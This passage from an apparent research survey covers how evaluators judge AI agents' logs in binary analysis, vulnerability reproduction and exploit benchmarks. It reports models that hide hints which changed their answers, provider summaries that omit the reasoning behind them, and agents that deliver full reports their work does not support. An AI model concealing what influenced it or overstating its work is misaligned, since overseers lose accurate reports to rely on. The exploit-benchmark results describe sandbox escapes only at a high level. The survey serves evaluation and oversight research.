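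A common test is to put a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions using it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. For example, the model was told that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or that the model had chosen it before. This took 41,832 runs, and in 10,276 of them the model switched to the suggested answer.

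The models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and was 79% for leaked answers but only 36% for answers the model had supposedly given earlier.

The exact percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this test, nearly twice its score in the 2025 experiment. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may explain the difference. Classifying the same responses by a second method raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. A model may also have switched answers for a reason unrelated to the hint, in which case it was right not to mention the hint.

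Young's most useful result for anyone designing a log is that models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. In a rougher test based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An evaluator who keeps only an agent's final report may therefore lose most of the evidence about what influenced the agent.

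In binary analysis, contamination could act like such a hint. An agent that recalls the flaw from its training data might write a convincing analysis that never mentions having seen it before. Young's results don't show how often this happens, because a hint in the prompt may affect an agent differently from something it recalls from training.

They also come from models that answer one question at a time. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points out that most research on faithfulness studies this setting, whereas an agent carries its reasoning into later steps, where a false belief can lead to further mistakes.

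Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested a very simple agent. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a 9-by-9 grid, collecting a key and opening a door on the way. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Typically, the choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could identify where the model committed to a move in its text. The choice had almost always settled before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier.

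The second part of the experiment showed that the text also influences the choice, so it is not just an explanation the model adds afterwards. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move that fitted the new text a probability of 60–67%, and the original move less than 17%. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed its preferred move in every case where it had been less than 70% confident in the move it eventually made, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence changed the move less than 10% of the time.

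So reasoning text can affect what an agent does even when it is a poor guide to when the agent decided. These results come from a small model on a grid and may not apply to an agent that works through a binary for hours, but they are a good reason not to dismiss the text altogether.

### When the provider shows only a summary

Many evaluators never see the model's full reasoning. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), in March 2026 DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave developers the raw text, while OpenAI and Google gave only summaries. It lists Anthropic as also giving developers the raw text. But *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), published in August, found that Claude's users received summaries about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that a summary could entirely omit the substance of that reasoning.

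Sometimes evaluators don't get even a summary of a model's reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) distinguishes between the internal reasoning that customers pay for, the summary that the provider returns, and the final answer. For the OpenAI models it tested, the summary was often empty, so it assessed only the answers.

A summary of an agent's reasoning may keep the main argument but omit what matters most for studying a search, such as leads the agent considered and dropped, or a remark that the program looked familiar. A summary without such a remark is therefore very weak evidence that the agent didn't recognise the task. Another model usually writes the summary, so an error in it may not be the agent's. The log should record whether its reasoning text is raw or summarised, so that readers don't mistake a difference between providers for a difference between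 agents.

### Checking a reason against the next tool call

Evaluators can check many of an agent's reasons against the rest of the log. For example, they can check whether the evidence the agent cites appears in an earlier output. In step 4 of the invented run, the agent claims that the command in reboot is constant. No earlier tool output included that command, so the agent had no evidence for the claim, though it might be true.

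The evaluator can then predict what the agent should do next if its stated reason is real, and check whether it does. After step 2, the agent writes that set_host probably handles user input, then opens set_host. This is only weak evidence that the stated reason is real, because the agent had just two functions to choose from. A more specific prediction is a better test. If an agent writes that a flaw needs a host name longer than 64 characters, and its next script tries lengths of 63, 64 and 65, the stated reason very probably shaped the script. If the script sends random text instead, the stated reason probably didn't matter much.

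Evaluators can automate part of this. *Mind the GAP* (2026) flags cases where an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The method detects only the phrases on its list and works only if the model's reasoning is visible. A similar check on binary analysis could flag leads that an agent calls promising but never follows up.

An agent's stated reason can match its action without having caused it, since both could come from a memory of the answer. Rerunning the step with the cited output altered, to see whether the agent acts differently, would give stronger evidence.

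### Which claims need the text

Tool calls and their outputs are enough to establish what the agent examined, in what order, how often it returned to the same code, and whether it tested a suspected flaw before reporting it. They can also reveal a report that the agent's work doesn't support. In the experiment by Doria and colleagues, 17 runs scored zero for understanding the program. In 12 of those runs, the agent made at most two useful tool calls but still delivered a full report.

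An agent's actions can also be evidence of skilled analysis, but the evaluator should check how often an agent choosing at random would appear to narrow its search the same way.

Claims about an agent's intentions need evidence from its reasoning text. If an agent never opens a function, the tool calls can't show whether it rejected the function or failed to notice it. Li and colleagues used rules that depend on the reasoning text to detect four search patterns in their logs. For example, an agent counts as abandoning a lead early only if it writes about several possible paths and later writes that it is dropping one. An agent that made the same choices without writing about them would not count, so if two models show these patterns at different rates, the difference could reflect how they write rather than how they search.

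## Search patterns found in large collections of logs

A single log can show how one run went, but not whether agents usually search that way, so some researchers look for patterns across hundreds of logs. Li and colleagues did this with 99,563 steps from runs on 521 firmware binaries, and concluded that the agents' search had a stable structure that nobody had programmed. If they are right, this is evidence that the agents weren't searching by brute force, because a blind searcher would have no basis for dropping some leads and returning to others. However, they didn't compare the agents with a random searcher, and several of their most striking numbers could come from a search with no structure.

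### Four patterns

Every agent received the same instructions to find routes by which untrusted input, for instance from the network, could reach a dangerous operation. An agent comes across many leads as it searches, such as functions or calls that look risky. Li and colleagues define four patterns in how it handles them. In early pruning, the agent considers several leads, drops at least one and doesn't return to it. In path lock-in, it stays with one lead even when some of the evidence counts against that lead. In targeted backtracking, it returns to a lead it had set aside. In knowledge-guided prioritisation, it ranks or chooses leads using what it knows about earlier flaws, for instance by starting with a function that programmers often misuse.

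Their rules look in the reasoning text for certain phrases and for the names and addresses of functions.

| Pattern | What the rule requires | Runs containing it | Average per run | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pruning | The agent mentions several leads and writes that it is dropping one. At least 20 steps follow, with no mention of returning | 83.5% | 6.4 | Slightly more often in the middle |
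| Path lock-in | The agent writes that it is choosing a lead, then names the same functions or addresses in at least 5 steps, over a span of at least 10 | 97.6% | 18.5 | 24% in the first tenth of the run |
| Targeted backtracking | The agent mentions several leads and later writes that it is going back to one | 93.8% | 1.9 | 47% in the last tenth |
| Knowledge-guided prioritisation | In a single step, the agent compares code with a known flaw or rates a warning sign, and also chooses or ranks leads | 97.6% | 27.0 | Fairly evenly throughout |

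An example of early pruning comes from a program named pptp-ondemand. The agent noted that main called a function from three places, and wrote that it needed to examine each call to see whether the function's inputs could come from outside. Several steps later, it noticed a buffer overflow in the function, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for data. It then concentrated on the overflow and did not return to the calls.

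The rule counts this as pruning whether it was sensible or an oversight. It could have been sensible, because a visible flaw deserves attention. But the agent had expected to learn from the three calls whether an outsider controls the function's inputs, so this could also have been an oversight.

Li and colleagues describe their rules as stand-ins for the patterns, not definitions, and the two don't always match. By their definition, backtracking happens after a substantial interval, but the rule accepts a return after a single step. One remark can also count twice. In the program 3322ip, the agent wrote that doSystemCmd was dangerous and that it should look for input that could reach it, and they use this remark as an example of both lock-in and prioritisation. Lock-in is also briefer than its name suggests. The median length was 7 steps, in runs that averaged 191. (The rule requires a span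 of 10, so the two measurements probably count steps differently.)

They see lock-in as useful because it keeps a long analysis coherent. But *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), which classified 200 logs of failed attacks, lists a similar behaviour, "premature commitment", as a recurring problem. Agents pursued one line of attack before exploring enough and missed easier ones. A count of lock-ins doesn't show whether the agent was right to commit.

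### The case for structure

Li and colleagues argue that the patterns are too regular to be ad hoc. Most runs contain all of them, and they tend to occur at different times and appear to follow a regular order. Of the switches from one pattern to another, 79.4% were between lock-in and pruning, as if the agent repeatedly committed to a lead, discarded alternatives and committed again. Runs with relatively more lock-in had relatively less prioritisation (a correlation of −0.845). Li and colleagues interpret these two patterns as complementary ways of controlling the search.

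The agents were not programmed with a list of leads or a procedure for deciding when to drop one, and their instructions gave them a goal but no strategy. The researchers therefore conclude that this control over the search emerged from the models' step-by-step reasoning. That is plausible, but each number needs to be checked against what chance or the counting method alone would produce.

### How common and when

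Nearly every run contains most of the patterns, which is unsurprising because the runs are so long. A rule that matched 2% of steps at random would match at least once in about 98% of runs with 191 steps.

The selection of runs made this more likely. Li and colleagues ran four models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0) on each binary but analysed only one of the four runs. They considered a run complete if it had at least 130 steps and ended normally, and if several runs qualified, they kept the longest. This suits a study of long searches, but longer runs have more chances to show each pattern. The rule would exclude an agent that finished the job in 60 steps in favour of a slower one. Li and colleagues report similar patterns across models, but not how many of the 521 runs came from each, so one model may have contributed most of them.

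The counting rules also affect when each pattern seems to occur. Pruning counts only if at least 20 steps follow it, and the last tenth of an average run is only 19 steps long, so pruning was bound to look rare at the end. A lock-in that begins early has more time to reach the five mentions it needs to count. Backtracking can happen only after an agent has set something aside, and some of the late cases may be agents reviewing earlier leads as they summed up. These effects probably don't explain everything, since more than twice as many lock-ins fell in the first tenth of the run as in the second. That suggests agents do tend to announce a choice of lead early.

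### The alternation of lock-in and pruning

The 79.4% initially looks like strong evidence, since only about 13% of switches would be between lock-in and pruning if the patterns occurred in random order. The expected share is low because prioritisation accounts for half of all detected patterns.

The sequences that Li and colleagues analysed cannot have been in chronological order. Their table of switches between patterns has none into backtracking, and the only switches into prioritisation come from backtracking. So in every run's sequence, any backtracking must have come first, followed by all of the prioritisation in one block. But in their timing data, nearly half of the backtracking happened in the last tenth of the run, and prioritisation was spread throughout. The cause may be a sorting error. Their published rules store the starting step of lock-in and pruning under one label and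 use other labels for backtracking and prioritisation. A program that sorted by the first label could have moved backtracking and prioritisation to the front.

Without backtracking and prioritisation, only lock-in and pruning remain. The researchers merged consecutive repeats before counting switches, so these two patterns had to alternate.

The agents switched from lock-in to pruning 1,947 times, which is no clear sign that they alternated more than a random order would produce. The 435 runs with any pruning averaged 7.7 cases of it, and runs with lock-in averaged 19.0 cases of lock-in. If every run had exactly this mix in random order, lock-in would give way to pruning about 7.7 × 19.0 / (7.7 + 19.0) ≈ 5.5 times per run, or roughly 2,400 times in total. The mix surely varied between runs, which would lower the number expected by chance.

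### The negative correlation

The correlation of −0.845 also follows largely from the method. Li and colleagues normalised the counts within each run before comparing them. The normalised values lie between 0 and 1 and average about 0.47 for prioritisation, so they are almost certainly shares of the run's total. Shares add up to 1, so when one rises, the others together must fall. Lock-in and prioritisation make up about 85% of all detected patterns, so when the share of one rises, the share of the other usually falls.

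We can estimate the strength of this effect by assuming that each detected pattern is lock-in with probability p and prioritisation with probability q, regardless of what came before. The correlation between their shares is then −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q))), which is −0.72 for their proportions in the data, p = 0.34 and q = 0.50. If instead the four counts vary independently from run to run, each by the same percentage, the correlation is close to −0.9. The observed value lies between the two, so it is about what unrelated counts would produce. Comparing the number of each pattern per 100 steps would avoid the problem, because those rates don't have to add up to a fixed total.

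Li and colleagues also measured the parts of the log where each pattern occurred. Some of these measurements depend on the detection rules, although they describe them as independent. The number of returns in a backtracking segment is 1 by definition, and the pruning rate is based on counts of words such as "skip" and "ignore" in the same reasoning text that the rules are applied to. Nearly all prioritisation segments were six steps long. This is probably just the size of the window placed around each detection, because the rule detects prioritisation in a single step, but Li and colleagues interpret it as stability.

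The tool commands are better evidence, because the rules don't use them. The agent returned to a type of command it had used before in 92.5% of lock-in segments, compared with 70.9% of pruning segments, even though the pruning segments were longer on average. This may reflect a real difference in how the agents worked, but it doesn't show that they chose their commands well.

### A shuffled-log test

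The researchers could get a random baseline from their existing logs. The test described here is a proposal that they did not run.

An evaluator would shuffle the steps in the log of one run, keeping each step's reasoning text, command and output together. The evaluator would then count the patterns in the shuffled log using the same rules, and repeat the shuffle and count 1,000 times. Suppose the real log contains 18 lock-ins. If the shuffled logs average 17, the count mostly reflects how often the agent mentioned the same few functions. If they average 5 and none has more than 9, the order of the steps matters. Shuffling is a standard way to measure chance. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), for instance, used 10,000 shuffles to test whether agents behaved differently under different experimental conditions, although it shuffled the condition labels,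 not the steps of a log.

The test would work for pruning, lock-in and backtracking, but not for the number of prioritisations. The rule for prioritisation is applied to each step separately, so the count would be the same whatever order the steps were in. An evaluator could instead check whether the agent later gave more attention to the leads it had ranked highly than to other leads.

Comparing real logs with shuffled ones would still be a weak test, because real logs have some order for trivial reasons. An agent can't open a function before learning that it exists, and it will probably mention the function's name for a few steps after opening it. A stronger test would compare real logs with those of an agent that has the same tools but, at each step, examines a function or address chosen at random from those in earlier outputs.

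A random agent writes no reasoning text, so the evaluator would have to redefine the patterns in terms of commands. Lock-in could mean that at least five of ten consecutive commands concern one function or its neighbours in the call graph. Backtracking could mean opening a function that first appeared in an output more than 20 steps earlier. If the real agents locked in no more often than the random one, their persistence would be weak evidence about their reasoning. On binaries with a known flaw, the evaluator could also count how many functions each agent opened before reaching the flawed one, which would measure skill more directly.

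### Patterns and results

Even a pattern that occurs clearly more often than chance would predict may not help an agent find flaws. Li and colleagues don't treat their patterns as predictors of success, noting that the outcome also depends on whether a binary contains a flaw and how hard it is to analyse.

Agents reported flaws in 198 of the 521 runs, or 38%. They reported 306 flaws in total, more than a third of which were command injections, where outside input ends up in a command to the operating system. An agent that reports nothing may be right, so the 38% is not a success rate. The researchers don't compare the patterns in these 198 runs with those in the other 323, so their study doesn't establish whether agents that prune or backtrack more find more flaws.

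### Successful and failed runs on source code

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) compared successes with failures, but their agents worked from source code, not binaries. In the harder version of their test, the agent must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the program.

In 200 randomly chosen logs of Claude Opus 4.5, a typical successful run had five phases. The agent took keywords from a description of the flaw, searched for the relevant code, worked out what would trigger the flaw, built a first input, and refined it using test results. In some failed runs, the agent produced arbitrary inputs without analysing the code or learning from feedback. In others, it misunderstood the flaw, filled its context with long outputs, or gave up after a few failed ideas.

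Shi and colleagues don't report how many successful or failed runs followed the five phases. Their prompt also told the agents to work in roughly this way, by learning how input reaches the program, tracing the code, building an input, testing it and revising it. The phases may therefore show only that the agent followed its instructions, although the pattern looks very much like the difference between skilled analysis and brute force. It is also unclear why the first phase involves a description of the flaw, since agents in the harder version didn't receive one.

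They also don't report hiding the outcome from whoever classified the logs. Someone who knows that a run failed may be quicker to call its inputs arbitrary. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which covers agents operating a range of software, shows one way to prevent this. A language model wrote a free-form description of each of 2,981 logs without being told whether the run had passed, and the researchers compared passes with failures only afterwards.

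### One wrong byte

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave small models a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and asked for an input that would trigger it. Of the 340 runs that submitted at least one input, 48.5% succeeded with the first. When the first input failed, the second succeeded 14.8% of the time, and each later input succeeded only about 3% of the time.

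That steady rate would be consistent with independent guesses, but it is low partly because most of the tasks left by then are hard. Individual logs show more clearly how an agent searches.

García-Carrasco and colleagues describe three runs on the image program GraphicsMagick. In all three, the agent had the right idea about the flaw early. One agent triggered the flaw with its first input. Another failed 27 times because the first byte of its files was the one for PNG images. The program expected a related format, MNG, and rejected every file before reaching the flawed code. The agent found the mistake by inspecting its file byte by byte, then corrected it and triggered the flaw with its 28th input.

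The remaining agent made the same mistake and never corrected it. It submitted 243 different inputs before it ran out of time. All of them had the wrong first byte, and 236 were the same length. From the 18th input onward, its reasoning repeated the same sentences.

That run began with skilled analysis and turned into brute force, which was done poorly because the agent never varied the byte that mattered. The agent kept naming the right part of the file format in its reasoning, so a rule that looks for repeated names could easily classify the run as a determined pursuit of a good lead. An evaluator has to look at the inputs to distinguish this run from the one that succeeded on the 28th input.

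The researchers also sorted all 36 runs on this task by whether and when the agent had the correct byte, which they could check exactly. In 16 runs the byte was correct from the start, and 12 of these succeeded. In seven, the agent corrected it later, and three succeeded. The 13 runs in which it was never correct all failed. In a broader comparison using capture-the-flag challenges, Benkraouda and colleagues also found more repeated commands in failed runs. In solved runs, agents more often moved on from analysis to writing a program that solved the puzzle.

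### Logs from a competition

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) presents logs from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. These systems also worked from source code. One log concerns FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. An automatic code checker had flagged a possible integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it.

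The agent first identified which of several test programs could reach the suspect function. It then tried a simple input and asked a second agent, which had a debugger, whether the input had reached the function. It had not, because the program had stopped at an earlier check for an identifier that was missing from the input. The second agent explained where the identifier belonged. After about 40 minutes and $4.25, the first agent had an input that triggered the flaw, which many hours of fuzzing on many processors had failed to do.

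The log is good evidence of skilled analysis in this run, because the agents identified the specific obstacle and what had to change to get past it. It is much weaker evidence of how the system usually works. Theori selected its examples from more than 100 gigabytes of logs, and reports that the system had spotted this flaw several times but rarely managed to trigger it. The system also starts three agents on each suspected flaw and stops the other two as soon as one succeeds, so some failed attempts end early and are hard to compare with the successful ones.

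The logs also record faults that can't be seen from the final result. In the FreeRDP run, several requests to a helper agent produced no answer, and the main agent usually got around this by asking a simpler or more specific question. Theori concludes that success alone does not show that such a system is working properly.

For one test run on Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents, the company published the log of every attempt to trigger a flaw, including failed attempts and those based on false alarms. A complete set like this is a better basis for estimating how often agents learn from a failed input.

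### What observation alone can establish

Comparing successful and failed runs can mislead, even with thousands of complete logs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for three agents that repair ordinary software bugs, failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer on average than successful ones. This difference alone does not show that a long log is a sign of aimless searching.

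Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared run lengths in 9,374 logs from 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted the same 500 repair tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took more steps than the unsuccessful ones on 63% of tasks, with an average of 44.0 steps against 39.6. Each agent's failed runs were longer because hard tasks take more steps and agents fail at them more often.

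Comparing different agents on the same task can also mislead, because the agents that succeed may be better ones that also happen to work for longer. Comparing many runs of one agent on one task would be better, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task. Even with many runs, a lucky early discovery could change both how the agent behaves afterwards and whether it succeeds.

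Observation can therefore show how an agent searched in a particular run, for instance that it corrected a mistake after a test or repeated it 243 times. With a suitable baseline, it can also show that agents narrow their search more than a random searcher would. It can't show that this behaviour caused the success, or whether it came from the prompt, general skill or memory of the flaw. To answer those questions, an evaluator has to change something and run the agent again. In the FreeRDP run, for example, the evaluator could alter the program so that a different check stopped the input. An agent that was using the debugger's results would then change a different part of the input.

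## Scoring a run stage by stage

An evaluator can also divide a task into stages and record which ones each agent reached. This gives failed runs partial credit and lets the evaluator compare hundreds of runs. It works less well when a stage requires only that the agent understand something, because the only evidence may be a sentence in the log.

### Eight stages from triage to flag

Benkraouda and colleagues built Reveree, a framework that scores agents on reverse-engineering puzzles, in which the agent must work out what a program does to recover the flag. They based its eight stages on studies of how human analysts work. In the example below, a program scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with a stored value.

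| Stage | What the agent does in the example | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Identifies the file type and processor | Fixed rules |
| Surface mapping | Disassembles or decompiles the program | Fixed rules, or the judge if the output is unclear |
| Control flow | Understands which check accepts or rejects the input | Judge |
| Recognising the algorithm | Notices the loop that scrambles each character | Judge |
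| Naming the algorithm | Identifies the scrambling as a known cipher, such as RC4 | Judge |
| Extracting constraints | States what a correct input must satisfy, such as its length | Judge |
| Solver | Writes a program that reverses the scrambling | Fixed rules |
| Flag | Submits the correct flag | Fixed rules |

The fixed rules apply only to the commands the agent ran and their outputs. If the agent never ran a disassembler or decompiler, for instance, it gets no credit for surface mapping. An agent can't earn credit by writing that it plans to solve the puzzle, or by opening a file with a tool's name in its filename.

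An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's log, scores the four comprehension stages. It receives the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and outputs, and a short description of how to solve the challenge. Benkraouda and colleagues remove the flag and any sign of whether the agent found it, because evidence of success might lead the judge to credit the agent with understanding the program. The judge may still sometimes guess the outcome, for instance from how the log ends. To credit a stage, the judge must cite a specific step and quote a few words from it.

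These restrictions are stricter than those in CTFJudge, an earlier system for all kinds of capture-the-flag challenges. According to Benkraouda and colleagues, a language model in CTFJudge reads the whole log in one pass, compares it with an expert's solution and rates the agent's general skills. A judge with that much freedom can give a high rating without identifying what the agent understood.

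### Stage coverage and progress depth

Reveree summarises each run with two fractions. Stage coverage is the share of the eight stages that the agent reached, in any order. Progress depth counts only the stages reached before the first gap, starting from triage. Benkraouda and colleagues illustrate the difference with three runs.

| Run | Stages reached | Coverage | Depth | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
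| A | Triage, surface mapping, control flow, recognising the algorithm | 4/8 | 4/8 | No |
| B | Triage, control flow, recognising the algorithm | 3/8 | 1/8 | No |
| C | Triage, surface mapping, solver, flag | 4/8 | 2/8 | Yes |

Neither depth nor coverage measures skill on its own. The agent in run B recognised the central algorithm but scored a depth of only 1/8 because it skipped surface mapping. Runs A and C have the same coverage, but the agent in A understood much of the program and failed, while the agent in C succeeded without showing any sign of understanding.

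Benkraouda and colleagues also report, for each stage, the share of solved and unsolved runs that reached it. They don't assume that a run with a flag passed through every earlier stage. That assumption would credit run C with four kinds of understanding that nobody observed.

### One expert's check on the judge

To test the scoring, one of the researchers, who had eight years of reverse-engineering experience, labelled all eight stages in 15 runs. The labels matched Reveree's in 113 of 120 decisions (94.2%), including all 60 on the four more mechanical stages. On the comprehension stages, the judge's labels matched the researcher's in 53 of 60 decisions (88.3%). Agreement was lowest for extracting constraints, at 12 of 15.

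The 95% confidence interval for agreement on the comprehension stages runs from about 78% to 94%, but this calculation treats the 60 decisions as independent. Four of the seven disagreements came from a single run, in which the expert credited every comprehension stage and the judge credited none, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. There was only one annotator, so it is also unknown how often two experts would have disagreed with each other.

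In six of the seven disagreements, the judge withheld credit that the expert gave. If this small sample is typical, Reveree underestimates how much agents understand.

### Where runs succeed and fail

Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 challenges, running each combination of model, prompt and challenge once. Twenty-seven of the challenges came from picoCTF, a competition for school students, and 61 came from NYU-CTF, a harder collection.

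GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised for programming, had the lowest solve rate, 44.7%, but the highest stage coverage, 62.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 62.4%, and a stage coverage of 56.3%. The researchers concluded from a sample of logs that Codex used tools and wrote scripts well but often failed to turn the results into a flag. It also gave up in 98% of its failed runs, while most other models usually reached a limit.

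Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61.3% coverage, almost the same as Codex, and solved 58.1% of the challenges. The contrast between Codex and Opus 4.7 is less striking when we look at where their coverage came from. Nearly two-thirds of Codex's lead in coverage came from picoCTF, which supplied less than a third of the challenges. Opus solved 93% of the picoCTF challenges but reached relatively few stages along the way. On NYU-CTF, coverage was much closer, at 58% for Codex and 55% for Opus, although Opus solved far more challenges.

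The results for individual stages give a clearer picture. This table shows the percentage of runs that reached each stage before the flag.

| Stage | NYU-CTF, solved | NYU-CTF, unsolved | picoCTF, solved | picoCTF, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Surface mapping | 64 | 82 | 6 | 36 |
| Control flow | 54 | 54 | 67 | 82 |
| Recognising the algorithm | 76 | 46 | 77 | 95 |
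| Naming the algorithm | 44 | 21 | 41 | 69 |
| Extracting constraints | 49 | 19 | 59 | 80 |
| Solver | 81 | 54 | 71 | 92 |

On NYU-CTF, agents showed an understanding of the control flow equally often in solved and unsolved runs. They recognised the algorithm in 76% of solved runs but only 46% of unsolved ones. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail because they don't understand the details of the program. Differences between the challenges probably explain part of the gap, because an unusual algorithm is harder to recognise and also makes the flag harder to recover.

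The same table shows that many agents wrote a solver without stating the constraints it was supposed to satisfy. This happened in at least 32% of solved runs and 35% of unsolved runs on NYU-CTF. Some of these agents may have understood the constraints without writing them down, and others may have written a script that tried many inputs. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the stage scores, but could by reading the scripts.

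On picoCTF, unsolved runs were ahead of solved ones at every stage before the flag, partly because agents could solve many of the easier challenges without a full analysis. Agents may also have remembered some flags, since some models could produce complete or partial picoCTF flags from the challenge description alone. Most of these challenges also came with source code, which leaves little reason to use a disassembler. Only 6% of solved runs reached surface mapping, and their average depth was 16%, barely more than the 12.5% for triage alone. Progress depth on picoCTF therefore mostly measures whether the agent used a tool it often didn't need.

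### Building a solver or rereading the program

Reveree also classifies every action as triage, reading code, running the program, scripting, checking an answer or something else. It then counts how often each type of action follows another. If n_ij is the number of times that an action of type j follows one of type i, the rate at which an agent moves from reading to scripting is

n_(reading, scripting) / Σ_j n_(reading, j).

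An agent that takes 20 reading actions and follows five of them immediately with scripting has a rate of 25%.

On NYU-CTF, this rate was higher in successful runs for every model. Benkraouda and colleagues express the difference as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher rate than a randomly chosen failed run, minus the chance that it has a lower one. Cliff's delta ranged from 0.22 to 0.38, so, ignoring ties, the successful run would have the higher rate in about 61% to 69% of such pairs.

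Failed runs contained more repeated commands than successful ones, with a delta of −0.36 to −0.48. In failed runs, agents also restarted the analysis of the whole program more often and spent more of their actions running or debugging it. The average number of restarts per run ranged from 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 9.6 for GPT-5.

This signature fits the idea that successful agents use what they have learned while failing agents repeat themselves. But an agent often has to write a solver to recover the flag, so moving to scripting is partly just a step in solving the challenge. Failed runs on NYU-CTF also lasted a median of 12.2 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for solved runs. A longer run has more earlier commands to repeat, so the share of repeated commands can rise even if the agent's method stays the same.

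The harness can also cause rereading. Benkraouda and colleagues used one in which a planning agent passes tasks to other agents, and an agent starting a new task may have to reconstruct what an earlier one had already found.

### Shortcuts and unwritten understanding

A fixed list of stages can make a good shortcut look like a gap in the analysis. Suppose a program decrypts the correct password and then compares it with the user's input. An experienced analyst might pause the program just before the comparison and read the password from memory, without working out the cipher. This is skilled analysis, but the run would reach few of Reveree's comprehension stages.

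The design deals with part of this problem. An agent that skips a stage still gets credit for later stages under stage coverage, though not under progress depth. An agent also gets credit for recognising an algorithm it can't name. Because the results for each stage are separate, an evaluator can see which successful runs skipped the analysis and look at them more closely. The scores alone can't show whether such an agent found an elegant shortcut, remembered the flag or made a lucky guess.

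The judge can less easily credit understanding that the agent never wrote down. It also sees the agent's tool calls, so it might find evidence in a solver's code that the agent knew the constraints. But an agent that explains itself at length has an advantage over one that says little, as with the rules that Li and colleagues applied to reasoning text.

One experiment suggests how much writing more might raise an agent's coverage. Benkraouda and colleagues tested ReAct, a prompting method that tells the agent to write down a thought before each action. On NYU-CTF, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 52% to 71% and its solve rate from 34% to 46%. The agent may have analysed the programs better, or it may have written down more of what it already understood. Codex also solved more challenges with ReAct, 36% instead of 28%, but its coverage hardly changed. Writing more therefore doesn't always raise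 coverage, but comparisons of coverage are safest between runs with the same model and prompt.

### Scoring what an exploit can do

An evaluator can test what the inputs an agent produces can do, instead of relying on what the agent says. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) does this for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It gives agents V8's source code and the patch that repaired each flaw, so it measures how well they can exploit a flaw, not whether they can find one.

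ExploitBench tests for up to 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers. The lowest tier only requires the agent's input to reach the flawed code, while the highest requires the agent to take control of the program. V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attacker who has gained some control over memory, comes between them.

The grader checks these abilities without an LLM judge. For example, it tests whether an exploit can read memory by hiding a random number there and checking whether the exploit returns it. It repeats each test three times with a different memory layout and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds every time, so a lucky guess at an address is not enough. Agents submitted 429 exploits that relied on fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit that way.

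Each model had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 turns each. Lee and Brumley repeated the experiment with automatic hints, general reminders that contained no clues about the flaw. The agent was reminded to submit its work if it had gone 50 turns without doing so, to concentrate on its best lead once it had used three-quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. The table shows the number of flaws on which at least one run reached each level.

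| Level reached | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview with hints | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 38 | 27 | 32 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 37 | 13 | 22 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran code of the agent's choice | 18 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

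In the last row of Lee and Brumley's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored zero. But GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws without hints, and Haiku never did, a difference that counting only the last row would have missed. The ranking of the models also depends on the level. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered 23, but Gemini gained control inside the sandbox on 16, compared with 13 for GPT-5.5.

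The hints had no consistent effect. With them, GPT-5.5 reached the level of control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, perhaps partly because the reminders made it submit work that would otherwise have gone ungraded. Gemini fell from 16 to 8, in part because technical failures ended more of its runs early. Mythos Preview's drop from 18 to 16 at the top level is too small to interpret with three runs per flaw. These counts are a form of pass@3, so they overstate what to expect from one run. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically did so in two of the three runs.

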